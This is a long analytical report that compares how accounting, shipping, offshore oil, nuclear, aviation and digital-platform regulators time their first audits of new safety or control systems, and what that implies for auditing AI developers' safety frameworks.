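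A year without a catastrophe does not show that a developer's safeguards work. A developer with excellent safeguards would probably have that record, but so would one with poor safeguards whose models were not yet dangerous. GAO rejects the equivalent inference in accounting, where finding no errors in the accounts does not show that the controls over them are effective. The accounts might be correct because the staff happened to make no mistakes.

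### How long other auditors wait

The closest commercial model is SOC 2, an accountants' report on data controls at cloud providers and other service companies. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed and whether they are in place on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked effectively over a period that companies commonly set at three to twelve months. Many companies start with a Type 1 or a short Type 2 because their customers want a report soon.

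The same audit period tests some controls many more times than others. In a three-month Type 2 audit, a daily backup check would run about ninety times, enough to lower the upper limit on its failure rate to about 3% if every run succeeded. A quarterly review of access rights would happen once. Three months suits ordinary data security because many of its controls run daily or automatically. An AI developer with six releases a year would release one or two models in that time, so a clean Type 2 report on its evaluations would be accurate about those models but weak evidence about the next one.

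GAO's sample sizes are even harder to apply to AI developers. Its basic sample of 45 items with no failures gives 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and the manual offers it for controls that operate more often than weekly. A developer's access reviews might happen that often, but its board updates, release decisions and threshold responses would not. At six releases a year, it would need seven and a half years to accumulate 45. Auditors therefore can't rely on standard samples for most of the commitments that make a safety framework distinctive.

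Certification bodies deal with the shortage of records by starting the audit early and returning later. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for organisations that certify management systems. The initial audit has two stages, and a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, specifies the purpose of each for AI management systems. In stage 1, the auditors study the system's design and decide whether the company is ready to continue. In stage 2, they evaluate whether the company has implemented the system effectively and confirm that it follows its own policies, objectives and procedures.

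The rules set no fixed gap between the stages. The certification body must allow the company enough time to resolve problems from stage 1, and must consider repeating some or all of stage 1 if the system changes significantly in the meantime. After certification, the auditors return within twelve months, visit again in the second year, and carry out a full recertification audit in the third. Certified companies must also report major changes to their systems without delay.

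This arrangement fits a new safety framework quite well, because the company gets comments on the design while it can still fix it, and the record grows with each visit. But the company receives the certificate before most of the evidence exists. A quarterly control might have run only once or twice by stage 2. If it ran perfectly throughout the three-year cycle, the auditors would have twelve clean uses and an upper limit of 22% on its failure rate. Auditors have to warn the company at the closing meeting that they examined only a sample and that this introduces some uncertainty, but customers who see only the certificate don't get that warning.

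Bank regulators require a track record before they let a bank use its own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital it must hold. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, the bank must show that it has already used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years (BIS, 2022). Under what regulators call the use test, the ratings must also play an essential role in real decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. A system that the bank built only to qualify is not acceptable.

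In three years, a bank gains far more experience than an AI developer would. Banks must refresh each corporate borrower's rating at least once a year, so a bank with 2,000 corporate borrowers would produce at least 6,000 ratings. A developer with six releases a year would produce eighteen evaluations, and if all were clean, the 95% upper limit on the rate of faulty evaluations would still be about 15%. Banks can also check how accurate their ratings were, because some borrowers default and banks must compare those defaults with their predictions. A developer that judges a model safe enough to release has no similarly steady supply of outcomes to check that judgment against.

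Two details of the Basel rules would nevertheless work for safety frameworks. First, improvements to a rating system do not restart the three years, which removes a reason to leave a bad procedure alone. An auditor of an AI developer would still need to check that a claimed improvement is real, because many of the revisions in Zhu's study weakened existing commitments. Second, banks must identify every case in which staff overrode a rating and track the outcomes of those cases separately. An AI developer could keep a similar log of launches that managers approved despite an unfavourable or unfinished evaluation.

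An auditor can also apply the use test in the first months, when there are too few releases for statistical analysis. If a developer has both a legal compliance framework and one of its own, the auditor can ask for the documents from the most recent launch decision and check which framework, if either, the decision-makers were using.

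## When do shipping, offshore oil, nuclear power and aviation audit a new safety system?

Shipping, offshore oil, nuclear power and aviation all have some check before operation starts and a later review of records, but the wait for that review varies greatly. Shipping inspectors want at least three months of records, while American offshore oil companies have up to two years before their first audit. Companies in these industries write their own safety systems within outside rules, much as AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor has to examine both the system's design and whether the company follows it.

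### Shipping: an interim certificate, then three months of records

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets the rules for safety management at sea in its International Safety Management (ISM) Code. The Code became mandatory for certain types of ship in July 1998 and for other cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more in July 2002. Each company develops its own safety management system, with documented procedures for operating ships safely and preventing pollution. The company needs a certificate for itself, called a Document of Compliance, and one for each ship, called a Safety Management Certificate. The flag state (the country where the ship is registered) issues these certificates or authorises another organisation to do so.

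A new company can't show how its safety management system works at sea until it is operating ships, so the Code lets it operate for up to 12 months on an interim Document of Compliance. IMO's *Adoption of Amendments to the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2000) sets out the terms. The company must already have a system that meets the Code's objectives, and it must show how it will put the full requirements into practice before the interim document expires. A company that adds a new type of ship can get an interim document in the same way.

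A ship can sail on an interim certificate for up to six months when it is new, when it changes flag or when a different company takes it over. In special cases, the flag state can add another six months. Before issuing the certificate, officials check that the master and officers know the safety management system, that the crew will have the essential instructions before sailing, and that the company has planned an audit of the ship within three months. These are mostly implementation checks, though the last one also makes the company start collecting evidence for the next audit.

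For full certificates, IMO's *2023 Guidelines on Implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2023) call for objective evidence that a shipping company's safety system has functioned effectively for at least three months, both ashore and on board. To certify the company, auditors need such evidence from at least one ship of each type it operates. The evidence must include records from the company's own internal audit. The auditor reads the safety manual before the visit and postpones the audit if the system looks inadequate on paper, so the design review comes first, as in the two-stage ISO certification of AI management systems.

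The three-month minimum and the interim certificate set a window for the audit. A new ship must have three months of records and pass its audit before month six, unless it gets an extension. A new company has until month 12. An AI regulator could use the same structure with whatever time limits it chose, because the minimum gives the auditor records to examine and the maximum stops a company from staying provisionally certified forever.

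IMO's guidelines give no reason for choosing three months. The closest thing to an official explanation is a table of each audit's purpose in *Types of ISM Code Verifications*, from Britain's shipping regulator, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency. The interim check of a company is meant to "facilitate initial implementation", while the first full audit confirms that the system is "fully implemented, functioning effectively" and able to support safe operations. Neither purpose implies a particular number of months. Three months may have been chosen for a practical reason, because a ship that keeps to its plan will have had an internal audit by then, so the outside auditor will have at least one to read.

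Three months of records provide little evidence about controls that the crew rarely uses, but later audits partly make up for this. Full certificates last up to five years. Auditors check the company within three months of each anniversary of its certificate, and check each ship at least once between the second and third anniversaries. The flag state can order more ship audits during the first period of operation, when it knows least about how the crew uses the system. It can also order an extra audit after a port detains a ship or after a ship returns from time out of service.

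According to IMO, the annual audit verifies that the system still functions effectively and that any changes to it comply with the Code. The second check is especially relevant to AI safety frameworks, because it lets a company revise its system without waiting for an auditor but ensures that someone outside the company examines the changes within about a year.

A Document of Compliance is also valid only for the types of ship it names. An experienced operator of bulk carriers can't start running passenger ships until officials verify that it can meet the Code's requirements for those ships. An equivalent rule for AI might require a new audit for a developer's first highly autonomous agent, even if the developer had a long and clean record with chatbots.

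### What shipping audits leave open

Audits under the ISM Code cover both compliance and adequacy. According to IMO's guidelines, auditors should assess how effectively a system meets specified objectives, but they can judge whether it achieves the Code's general safety objectives only by checking it against the Code's requirements. The guidelines also discourage flag states from adding detailed criteria, since companies might then copy "solutions prepared by others" instead of developing ones that suit their ships. Auditing AI developers against a detailed checklist could likewise lead them to copy solutions that don't suit their own systems.

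More than 25 years after the Code became mandatory, implementation remains its weak point. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), a trade body whose members' ships make up over 80% of the world's merchant tonnage, reports in *Proposals to improve the implementation of the ISM Code by Administrations* (2026) that IMO members widely regarded the Code itself as fit for purpose but saw implementation as a key challenge. A study for IMO recommended that flag states more closely supervise the organisations that audit on their behalf. IMO plans to revise its guidelines by 2028.

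Companies must audit themselves at least every 12 months. ICS considers this impractical for some ships because of their routes and a shortage of qualified auditors, so it proposes allowing a one-month extension. It also proposes more time to correct problems in exceptional circumstances. Its amendments would not change the three-month minimum. This suggests that shipowners find the minimum acceptable, but it doesn't show that three months of records are enough to identify an unsafe company.

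### Offshore oil: up to two years before the first audit

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, the US government required every offshore oil and gas operator in federal waters to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (Federal Register, 2010). These systems had been voluntary, and only 54% of operators had one in 2009. Most companies and trade groups that commented on the proposal wanted them to stay voluntary, citing what they considered an excellent safety record. The government replied that most accidents and violations over the previous ten years involved human factors rather than equipment failure.

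The current rule, eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (2026), requires a review before any new or significantly modified facility starts up. The operator must confirm that construction and equipment match their specifications, that operating and emergency procedures are in place and adequate, that staff have finished their training, and that it has acted as appropriate on the recommendations from its hazard analysis. The operator does this review as part of its own safety system, so it is not an outside audit.

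An offshore oil operator must have its first outside audit within two years of implementing its safety system, and further audits every three years after that. The operator sends its audit plan to the regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), at least 30 days before an audit. BSEE can change the list of facilities to be audited, which makes it harder for the operator to show auditors only its best ones. Within 60 days of finishing the audit, the operator must submit the report and a plan for correcting any deficiencies. BSEE can also order an additional audit after an accident or a worrying inspection.

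The regulation gives no reason for the two-year limit. According to an internal BSEE memorandum by Morris (2014), in *SEMS Program Summary*, the regulator used the first audits to determine whether operators had developed and implemented a SEMS and to set a baseline for measuring later progress. An early audit would serve the first purpose as well as a late one, but a baseline is more useful if the company has had time to put its system into practice.

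BSEE allows two years for an audit in ordinary waters but requires one much sooner for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. Operators there must have an audit in every year in which they drill, covering every facility while drilling is under way. For each facility, auditors must start and finish the offshore part within 30 days of the start of drilling. If the operator's plan for correcting problems is unsatisfactory, BSEE can shut down all or part of the operation.

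In August 2026, the Department of the Interior proposed revisions to the Arctic rules intended to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on companies. The changes that the Federal Register (2026) summarises mainly concern the monitoring of blowout preventers, cranes on artificial islands, suspensions of work, and exploration and development plans.

### What the first offshore audits found

US offshore oil and gas operators had to complete the first audits of their safety and environmental management systems (SEMS) by 15 November 2013. The rule applied to 84 operators, and auditors visited 447 facilities, according to figures published by the California State Lands Commission (2014). By the deadline, 86% of operators had shown through an audit that they had a SEMS and were implementing it. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) cited 12 operators for failing to demonstrate compliance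 (Marine Link, *BSEE Cites 12 Operators for Neglecting SEMS Audits*, 2013). By July 2014, another 10% had complied, leaving three operators under enforcement orders.

The audits were much less informative about how well the systems worked. Morris reports that many audits lacked the evidence needed to judge the systems' implementation or effectiveness. Auditors had mostly checked whether the required documents existed, and some operators submitted only a completed checklist. Reports varied so much in format, method and scope that BSEE decided a statistical analysis of the results would be meaningless.

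Operators widely reported having a procedure for managing changes to equipment and staff, but auditors found little evidence that they had defined which changes would require it. Google DeepMind's commitment to update its safety cases has the same gap. Auditors also found relatively few problems with the reviews that operators must carry out before starting up a facility, but Morris suggests this may reflect a poor understanding of the reviews' purpose.

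Companies with long-established safety systems generally matched their existing practices to the new rule's requirements. Those writing their first system concentrated on satisfying the rule and paid less attention to managing the risks of their own operations. Both kinds of company could pass, which is one reason Morris recommends adapting an audit to the system's maturity. If the system is new, the auditor might concentrate on whether staff have started to use it. An established company should also be able to show what its system has achieved.

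BSEE also heard that some operators had commissioned several audits to avoid reporting systemic problems. If one audit has a 50% chance of finding a particular problem, an operator that pays for three independent audits has an 88% chance of getting at least one that misses it. A regulator can prevent this by requiring companies to register each audit before it begins and submit every report, including those from audits they abandon.

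Two years was more than enough time to produce records. The first round was uninformative largely because auditors had not collected the right evidence or reported it consistently, which a longer wait would not have fixed. The regulator could have prevented this by specifying, before the operating period began, what evidence each report had to contain.

### The move to accredited auditors

Operators could originally use their own qualified staff for the audits. A second rule, published in April 2013, required them to use accredited outside auditors starting in June 2015. The leader of the audit team can't be affiliated with the operator, but other members can be the operator's employees. These employees' knowledge of the facility may be useful, but including them means that an outside audit may depend partly on the operator's own staff.

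According to BSEE (2024), the second round, from 2014 to mid-2017, produced 60 reports from all the companies still operating when it ended. Accredited auditors wrote most of them. By the fourth round, from late 2020 to late 2023, operators had programmes for all 17 required elements and were largely following their own practices. Twelve of the elements had improved since earlier rounds.

The other five included hazard analysis, mechanical integrity and management of change, which are among the most important for preventing accidents. Auditors kept finding similar deficiencies in these areas, and BSEE describes progress as "stalled". Many operators had fixed the immediate problem, for example by correcting a document or restocking protective equipment, but not its cause. Accreditation may have improved the audits, but operators still had to act on the findings.

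The fourth round also showed that the typical working drilling rig had not had a SEMS audit for several years, if ever. Auditors check only a sample of an operator's facilities, so a company could be up to date with its audits even though nobody had audited the rig it was using. The same could happen at an AI developer if auditors tested the controls on its public models but never looked at a more capable model that only its employees could use.

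BSEE thinks part of the problem lies in the rule, which emphasises documentation over managing risk as a whole. It recommended adopting a newer industry standard, and its *2025 Regulatory Agenda Table* (2025) lists a proposal to update the SEMS rule. Repeated audits gave the regulator evidence about its own requirements as well as about the companies, but that evidence took more than a decade to accumulate.

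### Nuclear power: review before start-up and again after the fixes

The nuclear industry has outsiders review a new reactor before it first starts up, because a serious accident could happen soon afterwards. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which plant operators founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident, sends experienced people from other plants to do the review. They interview staff, inspect equipment and watch crews train on a simulator to assess whether the organisation is ready to move from construction to operation. WANO can't observe how the crew runs the live reactor until its regular reviews, which it holds about every four years.

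The International Atomic Energy Agency offers governments a similar service. Its reviewers can visit a plant in the months before operators load the first fuel, and they usually return 12 to 18 months later, which gives the plant time to act on their recommendations. On the second visit, they judge whether the plant has resolved each problem, made satisfactory progress or done too little.

This follow-up would suit AI safety frameworks because it doesn't depend on how often the developer has used a control. Suppose a design reviewer tells a developer that its framework names nobody to approve releases. A year later, the reviewer can check whether someone now has that job, even if the developer has released only one model. The reviewer can therefore learn how the developer responds to criticism long before there are enough releases to estimate a failure rate.

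In 1999, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tested the Reactor Oversight Process, a replacement for its existing system for overseeing reactors. The new process combines inspections with numerical indicators of each plant's performance. The NRC tried it at nine plants for about six months, made changes and extended it to the whole country in April 2000. It then evaluated the first year and reported the results in June 2001.

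The pilot covered nine plants for six months, or four and a half plant-years. If a problem occurs once in ten plant-years on average, there was a 36% chance that it would occur during the pilot. The first full year covered more than 60 plant sites, which would raise the chance to over 99%. The pilot was therefore a good test of whether inspectors could use the new procedures, while the national evaluation could reveal rarer problems. An AI regulator could run a similar pilot of its audit method with two or three developers, but it could not then expand the pilot to dozens of similar companies.

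### Aviation: different expectations at different ages

Airlines, maintenance companies and other aviation organisations also need safety management systems. Regulators can't reasonably expect an airline that has never carried a passenger to prove that its system works. Many regulators therefore rate each part of the system on a four-level scale developed through an international group of aviation authorities. The table applies the scale to G42's promise to send its governance board a report on model capabilities every six months.

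| Level | What the assessor asks | What it could mean for G42's report |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Has the organisation documented this part of its system? | The framework promises the report |
| Suitable | Does it fit the organisation's size, complexity and risks? | The report covers the relevant dangers and goes to people who can act |
| Operating | Do people use it, and does it produce results? | Dated reports and minutes of board meetings exist |
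| Effective | Does it achieve its intended safety purpose? | The reports have led the board to deal with dangers it might have missed |

At first approval, regulators that use the scale generally expect every part of the system to be present and suitable. Once the organisation is working, they look for evidence that each part is operating, and they expect it to become effective as the system matures. Checking that parts are present and suitable resembles a design review, although judging suitability may also involve checking staff and equipment. Showing that a part is operating requires the kind of records that an operating audit examines. Showing that it is effective is harder, because a company can produce every report on time without becoming safer.

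European regulators adjust the interval between full rounds of oversight based on the organisation's record. They normally have to complete each round for an airline within 24 months. They can extend this to 36 months if the airline has managed its risks well, or to 48 months under stricter conditions, and they can shorten it if safety gets worse. An airline can get a longer interval only after the regulator has seen its system in use.

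The scale would also make early reports on AI safety frameworks harder to misread, because an auditor could rate a commitment "suitable" on publication day and mark it as untested at the "operating" level. BSEE's first audits would have benefited from this distinction, since a completed checklist and a system that had changed how people worked both counted as compliance.

### How well do these timetables fit AI?

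| Industry | Check before operation | First audit of the system in use | Later audits | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Interim check of the system, the plans for using it and the officers' knowledge | After at least 3 months; normally within 6 months for a ship and 12 for a company | Company yearly; ship at least once between the second and third anniversaries; renewal within 5 years | To confirm that the system works in practice; IMO does not explain the choice of 3 months |
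| US offshore oil | Operator's own pre-startup review | Within 2 years; in the Arctic, within 30 days of the start of drilling | Every 3 years; yearly for Arctic exploration | To confirm that a system exists and set a baseline; the regulation does not explain the 2-year limit |
| Nuclear power | WANO review; international mission if the government requests one | No common minimum; international follow-up usually after 12 to 18 months | WANO review about every 4 years | To check readiness, then allow time for corrections |
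| Aviation | Every part of the system present and suitable | During oversight after approval, with no common minimum record | In Europe, full round for airlines within 24 months, extendable to 36 or 48 | To match expectations to the system's maturity |

The long intervals suit industries whose technology changes slowly. A ship or an oil platform may operate for decades, so a two-year-old audit can still describe much of what is there today. Anthropic's framework went through nine versions in under three years. Under the SEMS timetable, its first audit could have waited until September 2025 and its second until September 2028. The rules that tie audits to changes transfer better to AI. Examples include the rules that require a new verification for each type of ship or an Arctic audit soon after drilling starts.

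These industries also have many more companies to compare than AI does. With 84 offshore operators, BSEE could see which problems were common and which belonged to one company. It later reported in *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations based on analysis* that operators with older facilities in shallow water had more deficiencies than those working mainly in deep water. If one company in ten had a given serious weakness, a regulator would expect to find about eight cases among 84 operators, but would have a 28% chance of finding none among the twelve or so AI developers with safety frameworks.

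A small industry also makes it harder to train auditors. Shipping auditors need at least five years of relevant experience and must complete at least four audits under supervision. If twelve AI developers each had one audit a year, a trainee who wanted to complete four in a year would have to join a third of the industry's audits. Trainees could practise on other kinds of company, but they would learn less about testing AI models.

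The most important difference from AI is that regulators in these industries can stop a company from operating. A flag state should withdraw a shipping company's Document of Compliance, along with the certificates of all its ships, if the company fails to request its annual audit or there is evidence of a major violation. BSEE can begin proceedings to disqualify an oil operator, and nuclear and aviation regulators can refuse or suspend a licence. An interim certificate is valuable to a shipowner because the ship can't legally trade without one. California's SB 53 relies on fines and doesn't require a developer to pass an audit before releasing a model. An AI developer could therefore let an interim certificate expire and keep operating, unless a law, a major customer or an insurer made that costly.

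## What happened when audits came in the first year of a new law?

Lawmakers have sometimes required audits almost as soon as a company's new duties begin. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, required auditors to examine large companies' financial controls from the first year it applied. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) also required audits of the largest online platforms from the first year, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of some hiring software before employers use it. Under the first two laws, auditors reported many failures in the first year, though research on Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that they also missed many. New York City struggled even to find out which employers had obeyed its law.

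### Sarbanes-Oxley: what the first audits found and missed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, which had disguised how badly they were doing. Under section 404, managers must report each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion. Neither can call the controls effective if the company has even one "material weakness", a flaw that leaves more than a remote chance of a serious error in the accounts.

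Larger companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. The audit was new, but an earlier law had required public companies to maintain the controls since 1977. Auditors therefore had more to examine than they would at an AI developer with a new safety framework.

In the first year, 598 of 3,801 companies reported ineffective controls, and in the second year, 402 of 3,907 did. These figures come from Scarborough and Taylor, who are an accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and an accounting professor. The later figures in the table cover auditors' opinions and come from two editions (including the 2021 edition) of *SOX 404 Disclosures*, a review by the research firm Audit Analytics.

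| Year | Share of audited companies with ineffective controls |
|---|---|
| First year (2004) | 15.7% |
| Second year | 10.3% |
| 2010 | 3.4% |
| 2015 | 5.3% |
| 2019 | 6.9% |
| 2020 | 4.6% |

Companies that reported ineffective controls in the first year were much more likely to do so in the second, so investors could learn something about the next year from a bad report. Of the 598 companies with ineffective controls in the first year, 154 (26%) reported them again, compared with about 7% of the other companies that filed in the second year. These rates are approximate because some companies entered or left the sample, but the difference is clear. A good first-year report did not guarantee a good second one, since most of the companies with ineffective controls in the second year had not reported any such problem in the first.

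Better controls probably explain only part of the later fall to 3.4%. The PCAOB, the audit regulator, replaced its original standard for these audits in 2007, so auditors in 2010 followed different rules. That year its inspectors started to check whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions, and found deficiencies. The number of adverse opinions then rose for six years, which Audit Analytics attributes partly to pressure from regulators. Some companies that passed in 2010 would probably have failed a more careful audit.

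Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had acknowledged the weaknesses while publishing the wrong figures, and that share fell over time. In another study, summarised by Global Compliance News, Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu looked at 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 (20%) had reported material weaknesses beforehand. The sample leaves out companies that never restated, so it can't show how often a clean opinion was correct.

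Some companies corrected their first reports. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compares 56 companies that disclosed material weaknesses for 2004 only in an amended report with 344 that disclosed them in their original report. Larger companies and clients of the four biggest audit firms were more likely to disclose late, so hiring one of those firms did not prevent the mistake.

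The audits may still have made accounts more reliable. Scarborough and Taylor cite figures showing that restatements fell by 14% between 2005 and 2006 among companies covered by section 404, and rose by 40% among smaller companies that were not yet covered. They conclude that good controls prevent restatements. However, the first audits may have uncovered old errors sooner at the larger companies, which would produce the same pattern.

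### What the first year cost, and who learned from it

Companies learned far more from the first audits than investors did. Charles River Associates' *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Costs and Remediation of Deficiencies* (2005) covers 90 large companies. On average, each company fixed 271 deficiencies before the year-end date on which managers and auditors had to judge its controls, and had about 77 left to fix. Managers and auditors had to publish only material weaknesses, and only five of these remained across all 90 companies, so investors saw almost nothing of what the companies had found and fixed.

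The same could happen with an AI safety framework. If a developer can correct problems before the reporting date, its published audit might include only two of the two hundred failings on its private list. A regulator would need to see the private list to learn from the first round.

Those 90 companies spent an average of $7.8 million each on the first year, about a quarter of it on audit fees. (The four largest accounting firms commissioned the study and supplied the data, and they had an interest in showing that clients benefited from the spending.) Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies and found a lower average of $4.36 million, 39% more than the companies had expected, according to Accounting Today's *FEI Survey*. PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (2006) reports that average costs in the association's surveys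 fell by 16% in the second year, and the association's own *FEI Survey* (2008) reports that they had fallen to $1.7 million by the fourth. Part of the first-year spending was on repairing controls that companies had neglected for years, which they would have had to pay for whenever the first audit came.

### Why newly listed companies get an extra year

A newly listed company doesn't have to assess its financial controls, or have an auditor assess them, until its second annual report. The SEC explained in the Federal Register (2006) that a first annual report already involves an audit of the accounts, many unfamiliar disclosures, and reviews by executives, directors and lawyers. Requiring a report on controls as well would add to that burden, and the SEC did not want its rules to influence when companies chose to list. It also expected that companies with more time would do the first assessment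 better and more cheaply.

How long a company has before its first controls audit depends on when it lists. A large company with a calendar financial year that listed in November 2007 would have had its first controls audit as of December 2008, about 13 months later. One that listed in April 2007 would have had about 20 months.

The SEC excused newly listed companies mainly because their managers were busy. None of its reasons was that auditors would have too few records, and a company may have kept accounts for decades before it lists. The rule therefore does little to support the idea that a new safety framework needs a year of use before an audit. The rule also requires the company to state in its first annual report that neither managers nor auditors have assessed its controls. An AI developer could usefully put a similar notice on a new framework.

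The SEC decided that at smaller companies that were already listed, managers should report on controls first and auditors a year later. It wanted to spread the cost and give the PCAOB time to revise its auditing standard. Because an auditor could contradict the managers' first report a year later, the SEC reduced the company's legal liability for that report. The Council of Institutional Investors opposed the delay, citing anecdotal evidence that small companies had not used earlier postponements to prepare.

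The auditor's report never became compulsory for these companies. The SEC had already postponed their deadline three times before the 2006 decision, and Congress exempted them in the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2012, Congress also gave many newly listed companies up to five years without an auditor's opinion on their controls. In May 2026, the SEC proposed keeping the requirement only for companies in its largest category (Protiviti, 2026). The SEC estimates that this would exempt about 60% of the companies that now need an auditor's opinion (Center for Audit Quality, *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*). Apart from any effect on evidence, postponing an audit has the drawback of giving its opponents more time to get it cancelled.

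### The Digital Services Act: nearly every platform failed something

Article 37 of the DSA requires providers of very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess their compliance with the law. The European Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and their providers' duties began four months later, at the end of August. The providers had to publish their first audit reports by 28 November 2024, about 15 months after their duties began.

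The overall result was negative for 18 of the 19, according to KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. Wikipedia was the exception, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes. The opinions on individual duties were much better. In another analysis, KPMG (2026) compares them across the two rounds:

| Opinion on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
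| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The percentages add up to 100, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditors declined to give an opinion.

A platform can do well on most duties and still get a negative overall result, because it has so many chances to fail. Suppose an auditor tests thirty duties and each has an independent 11% chance of a negative opinion. The chance of at least one is then 97%, or 84% at the second-round rate of 6%. The overall opinion is therefore a poor way to compare platforms or measure progress, and the same would be true of a single verdict on an AI safety framework with dozens of commitments.

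The second round, published in late 2025, covered 23 services, four of them for the first time. Compact counts 19 negative overall opinions, one positive with comments (Snapchat) and one fully positive (Stripchat), which leaves two services unaccounted for. Most overall opinions were therefore still negative, even though the rate of negative opinions on individual duties had almost halved. By then platforms had an extra year of practice and the first auditors' recommendations, which the DSA requires whenever an opinion is not positive. The published rates can't show how much the extra time and the advice each contributed to the fall, and some auditors may have become more lenient.

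Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, are the part of the law most like an AI safety framework. Most first-round audit opinions on these duties were positive or positive with comments, and only X received any negative ones, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Auditors checked whether a platform had documented its process for assessing risk and linked each risk to a countermeasure, and whether its paperwork broadly matched the law. A platform could pass all of these checks and still have misjudged how dangerous its service was, a weakness shared by America's first offshore safety audits.

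Some platforms also set the benchmarks for their own compliance, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out. If one platform promises to answer complaints within a day and another within a month, an auditor could fail the first for taking two days and pass the second for taking three weeks. Readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the second platform served its users better.

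In the first round, auditors issued disclaimers for four providers on the systemic-risk duties, meaning that they declined to give an opinion. The Commission was investigating all four over those duties. A longer operating period would not have helped these auditors, and KPMG found that investigations were still limiting the overall conclusions a year later. Auditors might be equally reluctant to give an opinion on an AI developer that a regulator is investigating, however long the developer has used its framework.

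### New York's hiring law: auditing a tool before anyone has used it

Local Law 144 applies to employers in New York City that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The city enacted the law in December 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm.

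The city's rules cover tools that have no record. Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning results for real candidates. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' data. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but the published summary must explain why and describe where the test data came from.

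The rule depends on how much evidence exists and sets no minimum number of months. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women. An auditor would need nearly 400 candidates of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A small firm might never process that many, though a large retailer might in a week.

An auditor of an AI safety framework could adopt the same order of preference: use real cases if there are enough, use simulated ones if there aren't, and tell readers which is which. Borrowing another employer's data has no good equivalent, because one developer's record of stopping dangerous launches is weak evidence of whether another developer would do the same. People who write simulated cases may also leave out what goes wrong in practice, such as applicants with unusual careers in a hiring audit, or an executive pushing for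 a quick launch in a framework audit.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). It also reviewed published bias audits poorly, and it has agreed to most of the recommended changes (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

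By then the city had been enforcing the law for almost two and a half years. Waiting longer would not have helped it find out which employers were using hiring tools in secret. AI regulators face less of this problem because there are few leading developers and they are well known.

### Which of these weaknesses does waiting cure?

A first audit can be weak because the company has barely used its controls, nobody has agreed what counts as passing, or the auditors are new to the work. The PCAOB's *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) shows that all three problems affected the first year of Sarbanes-Oxley.

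Many companies were still documenting and repairing their controls late in the year, so auditors often had to plan their work before there was a stable set of controls to test. When auditors found a weakness late, some accepted managers' assurances that another control made up for it, without testing that other control in operation. Waiting gives auditors more to test if the company uses the control in the meantime. A few more months would have given them time to test most financial controls, but might add nothing to the record of a control that an AI developer uses once a year.

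Auditors had no agreed criteria in the first year. The PCAOB issued its final auditing standard in June 2004, five months before the first financial years closed. Its staff were still answering basic questions about the standard in January 2005, and it published its main guidance that May, after auditors had finished most of the audits that its inspectors later reviewed. It then had to explain that a "more than remote" chance of error meant one that was at least reasonably possible, amid claims that some auditors had been stricter than the standard required.

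Nine audit firms had written their own method for judging deficiencies, with terms such as "upper limit deviation rate". The PCAOB accepted that this made audits more consistent but worried that the apparent precision had led auditors to rely on simple numerical cut-offs instead of judgement. Auditors of AI safety controls could come to rely on upper limits on failure rates in the same way. These limits show how little a short record proves, but they don't measure how much harm a failure would do.

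Delaying audits does not by itself produce criteria for them. Regulators could write many of the criteria in advance, but some ambiguities emerge only when auditors try to apply them to a real company. The PCAOB clarified its standard partly in response to questions from auditors and their clients, and it would have received fewer questions if it had postponed the audits.

Too few people were trained to test controls. Most of the audit teams that inspectors reviewed tested every area in much the same way regardless of risk, so some spent too much time on low-risk areas and too little on high-risk ones. The PCAOB expected auditors to improve with experience. But if every company had waited a year, the auditors would have been just as inexperienced when they started.

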